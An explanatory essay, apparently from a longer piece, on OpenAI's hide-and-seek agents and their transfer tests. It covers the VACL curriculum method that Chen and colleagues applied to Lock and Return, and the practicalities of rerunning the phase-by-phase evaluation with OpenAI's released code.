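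I think the second half of the forecast has come true, because tests of agents trained on varied tasks give a clearer signal. The first half is plausible, and the steering test in Kinetix is the best evidence for it. But no result here shows how much of the improvement is due to variety.

Researchers could test this by training one policy on hide-and-seek alone and another on a mixture of hide-and-seek and the games with food that OpenAI also designed. Both policies would need the same network, an input for the current goal and the same number of episodes. If the second policy learned the construction tasks much faster, the likely reason would be that it had used boxes for several purposes. Baker and colleagues' runs with less random arenas would be a weaker test, since those agents saw fewer layouts but used boxes for the same purposes.

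### What became of the original tasks?

Researchers later used at least one of the five tests to train agents. In *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used a multi-agent version of Lock and Return without the reward for getting closer to the target. Yi Wu, a co-author, had created the navigation tasks for OpenAI's tests.

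Their method, VACL, chooses which cases of a task an agent should practise. It works as follows:

1. Start with easy cases.
2. Sort the cases by how often the agents succeed, into solved, active (neither solved nor hopeless) and unsolved.
3. Train the agents, with more practice on active cases.
4. When an active case becomes solved, make small changes to it to create new cases, and discard any that are impossible.
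5. Gradually increase the number of agents or objects.

Agents trained with VACL succeeded more than 90% of the time on this version of Lock and Return. No other method in the comparison got above 15% with the same number of training timesteps. Chen and colleagues also reproduced ramp use from hide-and-seek with a success rate above 90%. They ran all their experiments on a single desktop machine.

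These results are about training methods, not what hide-and-seek teaches an agent, but they suggest that removing the reward for partial progress could make the original test more sensitive. Without that reward, a pretrained policy that sometimes locks the box and returns could have a large advantage, as the general agent did on Car-Ramp. Chen and colleagues used several agents, though, so researchers would first have to check that the single-agent version is also hard.

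VACL also achieved its result without a wide variety of games. As in XLand and Kinetix, much of the benefit seems to come from giving agents problems they can solve some of the time.

### Repeating the phase-by-phase test

OpenAI released much of what researchers would need to repeat the phase-by-phase test. The README of *Environment generation code for Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* lists hide-and-seek, Lock and Return, Sequential Lock and both construction tasks. It doesn't list Object Counting, the test with the most surprising result, so researchers would probably have to rebuild it from the published description. OpenAI has archived the code and expects no updates. It tested the code only on Mac OS X and Ubuntu 16.04, with Python 3.6, so running it on a current machine may take some work.

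The release also includes several saved policies, but the README doesn't list which phases they come from. Omidshafiei and colleagues analysed released policies from the first four phases, so at least those seem to be available. But their recordings had only one ramp instead of the two in OpenAI's main arena, so the policies may come from a simpler version of the game and may not be the ones Baker and colleagues tested.

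Four policies would be enough to check whether the construction scores really stay flat when forts appear, but checking whether the counting ability disappears in every training run would require new agents. The drop in counting happened somewhere between the first two phases, so these agents would only have to train until they build forts. That takes about 25 million episodes of 240 timesteps, or 6 billion timesteps, not much more than the 5 billion that each general agent in Kinetix trained for. Training several such populations and testing each one at regular intervals would be a far smaller project than repeating all six phases.
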